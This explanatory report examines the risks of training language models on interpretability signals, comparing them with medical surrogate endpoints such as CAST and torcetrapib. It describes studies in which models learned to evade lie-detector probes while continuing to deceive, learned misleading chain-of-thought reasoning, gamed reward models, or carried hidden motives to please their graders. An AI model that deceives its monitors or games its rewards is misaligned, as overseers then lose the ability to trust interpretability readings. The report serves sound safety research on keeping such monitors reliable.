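# Risks of Training Models to Make Their Interpretability Outputs Look Good

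## Interpretability signals and how a model can be trained on them

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes as it produces an output. Its tools turn a model's internal numbers or written reasoning into information a person can use, such as the probability that a statement is a lie. Developers have mostly applied these tools to models that were already trained. Some researchers now also use the results in training, so that a model gets a better score when the tool gives a favorable result. This training may improve the model itself or only the tool's results.

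An interpretability signal is the score or description that an interpretability tool produces. This report calls the tool a reader. The outcome is the property people care about, measured without the reader. For example, a reader might be built to detect hallucinations, the fluent but false claims that language models sometimes make. Its signal is the probability it assigns to each claim being false. The outcome is the number of claims that are false, which someone has to determine by checking them.

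### What training does to a model

A language model is a function that takes in text and produces a continuation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are adjustable numbers, typically billions of them, that stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step into an output. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its result to it, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Tools that read activations usually take their input from this stream.

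Gradient descent is the procedure that sets the weights. The developer defines a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and a computer works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that number. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full set of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes and η is the step size. A training run repeats this step many times. Each step depends only on the loss as written, so training can lower the loss through changes to the weights that the developer did not intend.

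In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader gives each one a reward, and the update makes high-reward responses more likely. The grader can be a program that checks a sum, a second language model, or an interpretability tool. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, so training maximises R − β·KL. R is the reward, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

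Preference training starts from pairs of responses in which a labeller has marked one as better. The older method trains a reward model to predict the labeller's choice, then trains the language model with reinforcement learning on the reward model's score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Cundy and Gleave (2025) note in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that under DPO the model generates no new responses during training, which limits how far it can explore.

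### Four kinds of reader

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from activations. According to *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), the best-studied form is the linear probe, which applies logistic regression to the activation that one layer produces for one token. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a coefficient in w, then adds up the results and a constant b to get a score, z = w·h + b. A high z means the property is probably present. Researchers need labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, to fit w and b.

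Activations can show whether a model is lying when its text does not. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the written reasoning removed, a probe larger than a linear one flagged 94 percent of that model's lies and 3 percent of the other's honest denials.

The accuracy of linear probes varies widely between models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used them to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones. Accuracy was at chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, 70 to 80 percent on models with more than 7 billion, and above 90 percent on versions trained to reason at length. The paper also found many separate directions in the activations that carry information about deception, from 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others. A single linear probe measures only one direction,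 so its score can change without a change along the others. Barez and colleagues also describe probes as correlational. A probe can show that the activations contain information about a property, but showing that the model uses that information requires an experiment that alters the activations.

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called features, from a large collection of activations without labelled examples. It expresses each activation as a weighted sum of a few features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how features are usually labelled: a person or a model looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. A label that performs well on one set of data may fail on another. The dictionary can also lack a feature for something researchers want to find. In *Natural Language Autoencoders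 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained into dozens of odd habits, all serving a hidden motive to please the software that graded it. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for one of the habits, chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive.

Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and reading it requires no access to activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that recent Claude models sometimes write, in simulated safety tests, that the scenario looks like a test. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites evaluations that found most frontier models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable through their chain of thought. But in its own experiments on grade-school mathematics, correct answers often came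 with invalid reasoning, more so on harder problems, even though there was no monitor and no pressure on the written reasoning.

The newest tools for reading activations describe them in words. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for texts that allow a close reconstruction. In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and the description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the line ending in "rabbit". To test whether this plan affected what the model wrote, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and altered related words throughout the description. They then converted both versions back into activations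 and added the difference to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the researchers counted the intervention as successful only about half the time.

The same description included a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. The reward is for reconstruction, so a false detail can survive if it does little harm to the reconstruction. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) took the related approach of training models to answer questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also built models of this kind, and found that rewording a question could shift the evaluation scores by 10 percent in either direction.

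Different methods of reading a model can also give different results. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, descriptions of its activations contained signs in 16 percent of cases that it took the situation for a test, while its written reasoning never did. In a test involving blackmail, the written reasoning showed such signs more often than the descriptions did, probably because the researchers had sampled only fifty tokens from responses several thousand tokens long.

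### Measuring, choosing and training

Measuring a finished model does not change its weights. Anthropic used its natural language autoencoder this way before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It also had automated auditors investigate the model with the hidden motive. Auditors with the autoencoder, but without the training data that had planted the motive, identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs, compared with under 3 percent with other tools. The autoencoder had played no part in training that model, so the model had no opportunity to adapt to it.

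Choosing applies some pressure. In best-of-n sampling a model writes n responses to a prompt and a score decides which one to keep. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the distance between the selected responses and the model's ordinary ones as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 32 candidates this comes to about 2.5 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and for 1,000 candidates to about 5.9. A thirtyfold increase in candidates only slightly more than doubles the distance, and the winner is always a response that the unaltered model could produce. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last. In the same experiments, without a penalty, its distance from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues warn against using this distance to compare the two methods, since they use it very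 differently and either one can reduce performance on the true objective if pushed far enough.

Developers can also choose among whole models or ways of training them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a less obvious version of this, in which developers read chains of thought to find tasks where a model can cheat for reward, fix those tasks and train again. Over several rounds, this may put "evolutionary pressure" on the written reasoning, even if no reward is ever computed from it.

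Training on a signal means including it in the loss, the reward or the preference labels, so that updates push the weights toward a better reading. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses one family of probes in three ways with the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3. Probes first scan a long answer for claims that are likely to be false. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and further probes score the attempt. During training, that score is part of the reward. After training, the model can write 32 attempts, and the same probes help pick the best. The reward probes were a frozen reader, meaning that they stayed unchanged during training, and they read a fixed copy of the original model.

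With every part running, hallucinations fell by 58 percent. The trained model accounted for 10 points of this, about a sixth, without the probes running. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections as the model wrote its answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate model with web search, judged the outcome. It had also supplied the labels used to train the probes, so any consistent mistake it makes would affect both the probe signal and the measured outcome. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

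Training on a signal can also happen by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a post in which OpenAI disclosed that graders could see models' chains of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8 percent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A grader that sees the reasoning may reward how the reasoning reads, and OpenAI's post warns that models may then learn to produce misleading reasoning.

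### Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints

Medicine distinguishes between indicators that provide information and indicators that substitute for the outcome itself. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints* (Biomarkers Definitions Working Group, 2001), by a panel that the US National Institutes of Health convened, provides the standard vocabulary. A biomarker is an objectively measurable characteristic that indicates normal biology, disease or the response to a treatment, as blood glucose does in diabetes. A clinical endpoint reflects "how a patient feels, functions, or survives". A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker intended to substitute for a clinical endpoint. For example, trials of blood-pressure drugs have long relied on blood pressure instead of counting strokes. The group expected few biomarkers to become surrogate endpoints, and it required anyone proposing one to specify which clinical endpoint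 it replaces, for what class of treatment and in which patients. For language models, the outcome corresponds to the clinical endpoint and training to the treatment. A signal that describes a finished model is like a biomarker, and it becomes a surrogate endpoint once developers take an improvement in it as evidence that training has improved the outcome.

### What a silent probe can mean

Cundy and Gleave assembled about 65,000 examples in which an assistant can either tell the truth or lie. For example, an assistant in a smartphone app has a log showing that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One possible answer admits the incident and another denies it. The researchers fitted a linear dishonesty probe on 5 percent of the examples and used it in labelling the rest for preference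 training. They assumed that labellers like a convenient lie unless something alerts them to it, so they scored a lie that the probe misses at 2, the truth at 1 and a lie that the probe catches at −1. Under the standard formula for turning scores into choices, labellers prefer an undetected lie to the truth with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73 percent of the time.

Suppose that after such training the probe stops firing. The model may have become honest and now admit the incident, or it may still deny it in answers that the probe no longer classifies correctly. The probe's score alone doesn't determine how likely each explanation is, but checking the answers against the log would show which is right. Cundy and Gleave did an equivalent check, using another language model as judge, and found both results. Some training runs produced honest models, while others produced models that evaded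 the probe and deceived in more than 85 percent of their answers. The central question about training on interpretability signals is what determines which result occurs.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, tells developers never to train a model on interpretability signals, whereas *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes as its only alignment training signal. Frozen probes reading the model being trained soon stopped detecting the unwanted behaviour, although it continued. Training against probes that the researchers kept updating reduced harmful answers and improved honesty. Prasad and colleagues found that their model learned to correct its claims more readily than to exploit the reward probes, but they add that this could change with further optimisation.

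## Drugs that improved a biomarker and worsened outcomes

Medicine has often tested whether improving a measurement also improves outcomes, because researchers can give a drug to thousands of people and count the deaths. In several well-known cases, a drug improved the biomarker it targeted, but more of the people taking it died or broke bones. These findings come from randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison group, usually one that takes a placebo (a dummy pill). Random assignment makes large groups similar at the start, so a clear difference in deaths later probably comes from the drug.

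### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who have had a heart attack have premature ventricular beats, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, describe these beats as a risk factor for sudden death that doctors often treated with drugs. According to *Can measurements show if a treatment works?*, by Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (2020), doctors prescribed the drugs in large numbers during the 1980s, after early studies showed that they made electrocardiograms look normal again and experts concluded that this would lower the risk of death.

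The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. Enrolment began in June 1987. According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026), patients qualified if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. The researchers first gave patients the drugs openly and randomised only those who responded, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

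Every patient in the trial had therefore already shown the desired change in the biomarker. The trial then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. This design favoured the drugs, since it left out patients whose arrhythmia they didn't suppress. It also rules out failure to suppress the arrhythmia as an explanation for the result.

The researchers randomised 1,498 patients to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, the cause of death that the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo, and causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 and 5.

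The trial's safety board had been surprised to see the difference in April 1989, and the researchers stopped both drugs but continued testing a third, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it, and the researchers ended that trial early too. Long-term treatment with moricizine showed no benefit.

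Echt and colleagues could not explain the extra deaths. Nonfatal problems, including further heart attacks and heart failure, were equally common in both groups. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report with a literature review, likewise reports that arrhythmias and ischaemia (a shortage of blood reaching the heart muscle) occurred at similar rates, but were more often fatal in patients on the drugs.

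Later work points to an interaction between the drugs and ischaemia. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that encainide and flecainide multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in CAST patients who had had a non-Q-wave heart attack, and by 1.7 in those who had had a Q-wave heart attack. Non-Q-wave attacks tend to leave more living muscle at risk of losing its blood supply again. Experiments in dogs fit this explanation. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that flecainide caused dangerous rhythms in dogs during acute ischaemia at 0.75 micromoles per litre, which is within the range doctors aim for in patients. It took about twenty times as much to cause them in dogs whose hearts had healed after an infarction.

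If this explanation is right, the drugs suppressed premature beats in ordinary conditions but made the heart more likely to stop pumping when its blood supply fell. Counting premature beats on an ordinary day could not have revealed that danger. The evidence for the explanation is indirect because it comes from a comparison of subgroups and from animals.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles called lipoproteins. People with more cholesterol in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) tend to have fewer heart attacks, and people with more in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) tend to have more. Statins, the standard cholesterol drugs, lower LDL. But NEJM Journal Watch noted that low HDL remains a risk factor even in patients on statins whose LDL is low, so raising HDL looked like the obvious next step.

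Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles. Genetic and animal evidence supported blocking CETP, in addition to a correlation in patients. *Structure-based mechanism and inhibition of cholesteryl ester transfer protein* explains that people with inherited CETP deficiency have high HDL, and that CETP inhibition in rabbits raised HDL and reduced arterial disease. According to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, torcetrapib raised HDL by 60 to 100 percent and lowered LDL by up to 20 percent in early human studies.

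The ILLUMINATE trial randomised 15,067 patients, most with cardiovascular disease and the rest with diabetes. All took atorvastatin, a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, mean HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72 percent, from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre, and LDL had fallen by 25 percent. Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had also risen, by 5.4 millimetres of mercury.

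The trial ended early, on 2 December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days. By then, 93 people had died on torcetrapib and 59 on atorvastatin alone. Major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, had affected 464 and 373 people respectively. A hazard ratio compares event rates in the two groups, and a value above 1 means more events on the drug. The hazard ratio for death was 1.58, with a 95 percent confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) from 1.14 to 2.19. For major cardiovascular events it was 1.25.

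The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often than those whose pressure rose less, although the rise in blood pressure was the first suspected cause of the harm. Torcetrapib also increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium, and the patients whose potassium fell most had a higher risk of death. The investigators found the link between potassium and death only by searching the data afterwards, and they could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

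Several later findings suggest that these side effects came from torcetrapib's chemistry rather than its action on CETP. *High-Density Lipoprotein* notes that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* compared the drug with natural genetic variation and found that its effect on blood pressure was in the opposite direction to the one predicted from genetically lower CETP. Manufacturers then had to check later CETP inhibitors for these effects, and *Roles of peripheral lipoproteins and cholesteryl ester transfer protein* reports that four of them had no clinically relevant effect on blood pressure or the hormones involved.

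Side effects alone don't fully explain torcetrapib's results. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that they would have had to cancel the large benefit expected from higher HDL and lower LDL before causing any net harm. Its arithmetic is doubtful, since it adds up percentage changes in mortality until they reach 125 percent, but the expected benefit was indeed missing. Dalcetrapib, a CETP inhibitor that did not raise blood pressure, increased HDL by 31 to 40 percent and prevented no cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib, which also lowers LDL, did reduce major coronary events. Most likely, torcetrapib had a harmful side effect, and its most impressive effect, the rise in HDL, did little to help patients.

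### Sodium fluoride and bone density

Osteoporosis makes bones thin and easy to break, and women whose bones contain less mineral have more fractures. Fluoride increases bone mass, and uncontrolled studies had suggested that it prevented spinal fractures. Almost no well-controlled trials had counted fractures, so in the early 1980s the US National Institutes of Health asked researchers to propose such trials.

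One of the resulting trials, published in 1990, randomised 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and at least one fractured vertebra to take either 75 milligrams of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years. All of them also took calcium. Compared with placebo, fluoride increased bone density by 35 percent in the lower spine and 12 percent in the neck of the thigh bone, but reduced it by 4 percent in the shaft of the radius, a bone in the forearm.

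The fluoride group had denser spines but no fewer new vertebral fractures than the placebo group (163 versus 136, a difference that could easily be chance). It also had three times as many fractures outside the spine (72 versus 24).

The density measurements partly explain the result. Fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine, which is mainly cancellous (spongy inner) bone, but reduced it in the shaft of the radius, which is mainly cortical (hard outer) bone. A scan of the spine alone would have missed that loss. The new bone may also have been weaker, which a density scan would not detect because it measures how much mineral a bone contains, not how well it resists breaking.

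The trial had weaknesses. Only 66 women in the fluoride group and 69 in the placebo group completed it, and side effects forced dose reductions in 54 women on fluoride and 24 on placebo. In *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis*, a set of letters to the journal that published the trial, critics argued that its design may have exaggerated the risks and understated the benefits. But Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) pooled the available trials in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* and also found denser spines without fewer vertebral fractures. At higher doses, an increase in density that looked like a stronger treatment effect came with more fractures elsewhere in the body.

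### Venetoclax and progression-free survival

Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. It produces results sooner than overall survival, which counts only deaths. In the BELLINI trial, 291 people whose multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, had returned or resisted treatment took two standard drugs. Of these, 194 were randomly assigned to also take venetoclax, which makes cancer cells more likely to die, and the other 97 to also take a placebo.

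The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2019) analysed the results of the BELLINI trial after a median follow-up of about 18 months. Patients on venetoclax went a median of 22.4 months without progression or death, compared with 11.5 months on placebo. More sensitive tests found no remaining cancer cells in 13 percent of patients on venetoclax and 1 percent of those on placebo. Yet 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax (21 percent) had died, compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11 percent), a hazard ratio of 2.03. The FDA halted enrolment in BELLINI and in other myeloma trials of the drug.

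Progression-free survival improved even though it counts deaths, because progression was much more common than death in this period. Venetoclax delayed enough progressions to outweigh the additional deaths in the combined measure.

The difference in overall survival shrank as the trial went on. *Recent Advances in the Treatment of Patients with Multiple Myeloma* gives a hazard ratio for death of 1.46 at 28.6 months. *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.19 in the final analysis, at 45.6 months, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.77. That interval is compatible with both moderate harm and a small benefit. Progression-free survival was still twice as long on venetoclax, at 23.4 months against 11.4. BELLINI is therefore weaker evidence of harm than CAST, but it shows that doubling the surrogate, progression-free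 survival, brought no visible gain in overall survival. Kumar and colleagues advise against using venetoclax in the general population of such patients.

The ASCO Post attributes the excess deaths to infections. In the FDA's figures, serious infections were about equally common in the two groups, at 28 and 27 percent, so infections may have been deadlier in patients taking venetoclax. The drug may still suit some patients. Among 35 whose cancer cells carried a particular chromosome rearrangement, it delayed progression much more than in the trial as a whole.

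PI3K inhibitors, which block a growth signal in blood cancers, have shown the same pattern. At a meeting in April 2022, the FDA told its advisers about six randomised trials of them. According to *Development and safety of PI3K inhibitors in cancer*, the drugs delayed progression, or seemed to, but survival tended to be worse, possibly because of toxicity. In one trial in the FDA's slides from that meeting, 12 of 157 patients taking the PI3K inhibitor idelalisib died, compared with 4 of 154 not taking it.

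### Surrogates that predicted the outcome

Other biomarkers have worked well as surrogates, and blood pressure is among the best supported. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites combined data from 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which the benefit to patients was proportional to the reduction in blood pressure.

The evidence for LDL cholesterol came from the statin trials. A Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, reported in 1994, randomised 4,444 people with heart disease to the drug or placebo. LDL fell by about 35 percent in the simvastatin group, and over roughly five years 182 people in that group died, compared with 256 on placebo. Many later trials of other statins had results in the same direction.

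The first HIV drugs raised the number of certain immune cells, which falls as the disease progresses. Regulators approved them without proof that fewer people would develop AIDS, because the disease moved quickly and there was no alternative, according to the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. Researchers later turned to viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood. In a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients, adding the drug indinavir to two older ones suppressed the virus much further. Of patients on all three drugs, 6 percent developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent on the older drugs alone. *Surrogate outcomes*, a review by Canada's Common Drug Review of its own decisions, found that its reviewers had accepted viral load in every application for an HIV drug.

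Confidence in a surrogate can fall and then recover, as it did with LDL and the drug ezetimibe. Ezetimibe lowers LDL by making the gut absorb less cholesterol, whereas statins make the liver produce less. The ENHANCE trial gave simvastatin, a statin, to 720 people with inherited high cholesterol and added ezetimibe for half of them. After two years, LDL had fallen by 56 percent with ezetimibe and by 39 percent without it. But the trial's main measure was a different surrogate, the thickness of the carotid artery wall in the neck, and ezetimibe made no difference to it. After the results came out in 2008, many cardiologists doubted that lowering LDL in this way helped anyone.

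The IMPROVE-IT trial settled the question by counting cardiovascular events in 18,144 people who had recently been in hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina, and who were randomised to simvastatin with ezetimibe or simvastatin alone. Average LDL was about 54 milligrams per decilitre with ezetimibe and 70 without it. Over seven years, 32.7 percent of the ezetimibe group and 34.7 percent of the simvastatin-only group died of cardiovascular disease or had a major event such as a heart attack or stroke. The benefit was small, but about as large as expected from the difference in LDL, based on the statin trials. Overall mortality was the same in both groups.

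So LDL had been the better guide for ezetimibe and measurements of the artery wall had been misleading, but the reverse was true for torcetrapib. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes two imaging trials in which torcetrapib improved both HDL and LDL but not carotid wall thickness. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, so anyone relying on LDL would have expected it to prevent heart attacks.

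A biomarker can be a sound target for one class of drug and a poor one for another. The Institute of Medicine's *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic Disease* (2010) judged the data good enough to use LDL as a surrogate for some cardiovascular outcomes with statins, but not with other cardiovascular treatments, foods or supplements. It did not accept HDL as a surrogate at all, although HDL helps predict a person's risk.

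The same distinction appears in diabetes, where trials measure HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Canadian reviewers never questioned this measure for insulin in type 1 diabetes, but they rejected it for two of three oral drugs for type 2. One reason for caution is rosiglitazone. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* recounts that regulators approved the drug around 2000 because it lowered blood sugar. Later trials found no cardiovascular benefit, more hospital admissions for heart failure and possibly more heart attacks.

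Training methods for language models correspond to drug classes, so evidence that a signal tracks the outcome under one method is weak evidence that it does so under another.

### How often surrogates mislead

CAST and ILLUMINATE are famous because their results were so bad, which makes them weak evidence about the typical surrogate. A broader set of trials gives a fairer estimate. Between 1990 and 2011, three leading medical journals published 220 cardiovascular trials with a surrogate as the main endpoint, and 157 of them had a positive result. Researchers followed up only 59 of the 220 with a trial of clinical outcomes. Among the treatments that had succeeded on the surrogate, the later trial confirmed a benefit for 24 and failed to confirm it for 20. Only three treatments failed on the surrogate and then helped patients, so in this field a bad surrogate result was more informative than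 a good one.

The 59 treatments may differ from the rest, because researchers do not choose at random which treatments to test again, so the 45 percent failure rate may not apply to treatments in general. A treatment that fails to show a benefit also has not necessarily done harm.

Cancer drugs approved on a surrogate endpoint often fail to show a survival benefit in later trials. In *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024) examined 392 FDA approvals from 2006 to 2023. Of the approvals based on a surrogate, 147 later had a randomised test of overall survival, and 38 of those (26 percent) showed a benefit. One passage in the paper instead gives 29 of 153 (19 percent). Both figures come from a generous rule that counted a drug as successful if any trial was positive.

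Here too, most of the failures were failures to prove a survival benefit. The median hazard ratio for death in the later tests was 0.78, so in most of them the survival estimate favoured the drug. Trials designed to measure progression are often too small or too short to establish a difference in survival. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* (2025) found a similar pattern in a narrower analysis. In it, 11 of 28 trials with a surrogate as the main endpoint showed longer survival, and in 7 the difference was statistically significant.

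Surrogates also tend to make treatments look better than they are. Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (*Comparison of treatment effect sizes*, 2013) compared 84 trials that used surrogates with 101 similar trials that used outcomes such as survival. The average odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bad result with and without the treatment, was 0.51 in the surrogate trials and 0.76 in the others. A lower ratio means a larger benefit. After adjustment for differences between the trials, the effects in the surrogate trials were 46 percent larger. Positive effects were found in 62 percent of the surrogate trials and 37 percent of the others.

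The two groups of trials tested different treatments, so the comparison can't show that any particular surrogate was wrong. The gap also shrank to 28 percent, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers adjusted for more of the surrogate trials being at a single hospital. But the surrogate trials were about half the size of the others, with a median of 371 participants compared with 741, and small trials are worse at detecting rare harms. A trial of 371 people could not detect an excess of deaths like the one in ILLUMINATE, which was roughly one for every 220 people treated.

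None of these studies measured how often a drug improves a surrogate and leaves patients worse off. Ciani and colleagues call complete failures "relatively rare" in their introduction, but they did not test this. For many surrogates, the data needed for an estimate do not exist. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) covers 37 surrogates on an FDA list for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the researchers found no suitable pooled analysis of clinical trials comparing a treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on patients.

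## Why moving an indicator can leave the outcome unchanged or worse

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), by the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, describes four reasons why a treatment can improve a surrogate and still fail to help patients. The reasons concern how the disease leads to the outcome, where the surrogate lies on that causal path, and what the treatment changes. Fleming gave examples of all four in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Each reason has a rough counterpart in neural networks.

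### Four ways a surrogate can fail

A surrogate may predict an outcome without being part of what causes it. Among pregnant women with HIV, those with more CD4 cells (immune cells that the virus destroys) are much less likely to pass the virus to their babies. Interleukin-2 raises the CD4 count, but Fleming explained that giving it late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission, because the CD4 count is not part of the mechanism. The count and the risk probably both reflect how far the infection has advanced. A marker like this can still help with diagnosis and prognosis, which require only a correlation.

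The counterpart in a neural network is a probe that detects information the model does not use. Suppose a model makes most of its false claims about obscure people, and a hallucination probe has learned to detect obscurity instead of hallucination. Training could lower the probe's score by changing how the model represents obscure people, without changing the claims. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for reward models. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and optimising its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

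The comparison is loose because a CD4 count is a fact about the body, whereas a probe's score is the output of an instrument. The activations behind the score may cause an answer, but the score itself never does. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar situation among the hard cases for surrogates, in which researchers have only proxies for a true intermediate step that nobody observes. The cases also differ because interleukin-2 does not change whether CD4 cells affect transmission, whereas training alters the network itself. A direction in the activations that influenced the answers before training may no longer do so afterwards.

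In other cases a disease harms patients in several ways, and the treatment blocks only the one that the surrogate reflects. Some patients carry gut bacteria called enterococci that resist the antibiotic vancomycin and can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. A trial that counted these infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers considered measuring whether a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut instead. Fleming objected that the bacteria also live elsewhere, such as on the skin, and that a level too low to detect is not zero. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, note that outcomes such as survival often depend on many factors, which reduces the expected effect of any one treatment. This makes surrogates attractive, but a surrogate that captures one factor may miss the others.

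The many deception-related directions that Boxo and colleagues found suggest that something similar could happen in language models. If several of these directions help to cause deception, training against one linear probe might change the direction it measures while the model keeps deceiving through the others. But the incentives differ from those in medicine. Clearing bacteria from the gut does not normally help bacteria on the skin, whereas Cundy and Gleave's simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth, so the training encouraged any form of lying that the probe did not detect.

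The outcome can also improve without any change in the surrogate. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune systems are weak. Researchers planned to test gamma-interferon by measuring how well it helped the children's bodies kill bacteria, but they worried that this surrogate might mislead them, so they measured serious infections instead. The drug reduced serious infections by 70 percent and had no effect on bacterial killing. If the researchers had measured only bacterial killing, they would have rejected an effective treatment.

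Similarly, a model trained to look facts up before answering might make fewer false claims while a probe that measures its confidence in its own memory shows no change. This is mainly a danger for developers who use a signal to compare training methods, because training will usually move a signal that is part of the loss.

Treatments can also have effects unrelated to the disease process, as torcetrapib and the drugs in CAST did. Fleming gave another example from a trial that compared high and standard doses of Epogen, which stimulates red blood cell production, in people with kidney failure. In both groups, each ten-point increase in hematocrit (the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells) was associated with a 30 percent lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by almost ten points more than the standard dose, which suggested it would reduce deaths by at least 25 percent.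 But the high-dose group had 30 percent more deaths, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

Effects of this kind can also cancel a benefit. Fleming cited a pooled analysis of 50 trials of early cholesterol-lowering treatments. The treatments reduced LDL by 10 percent, and deaths from coronary heart disease fell, but deaths from other causes rose and overall survival stayed the same. Because a trial measures only the sum of a treatment's effects, a drug may reduce heart attacks by exactly the amount its effect on the surrogate predicts and still have a hidden benefit and a hidden harm that cancel out.

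Training has side effects too, because the weights that affect a probe's score also affect the model's other behavior. A model trained to lower the score might refuse more questions, give vaguer answers or lose unrelated skills. Developers can test for these effects, as drug companies test for toxicity, if they think of the right tests. Training can also make the probe itself less accurate, a side effect that none of these drugs had.

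### The surrogate paradox

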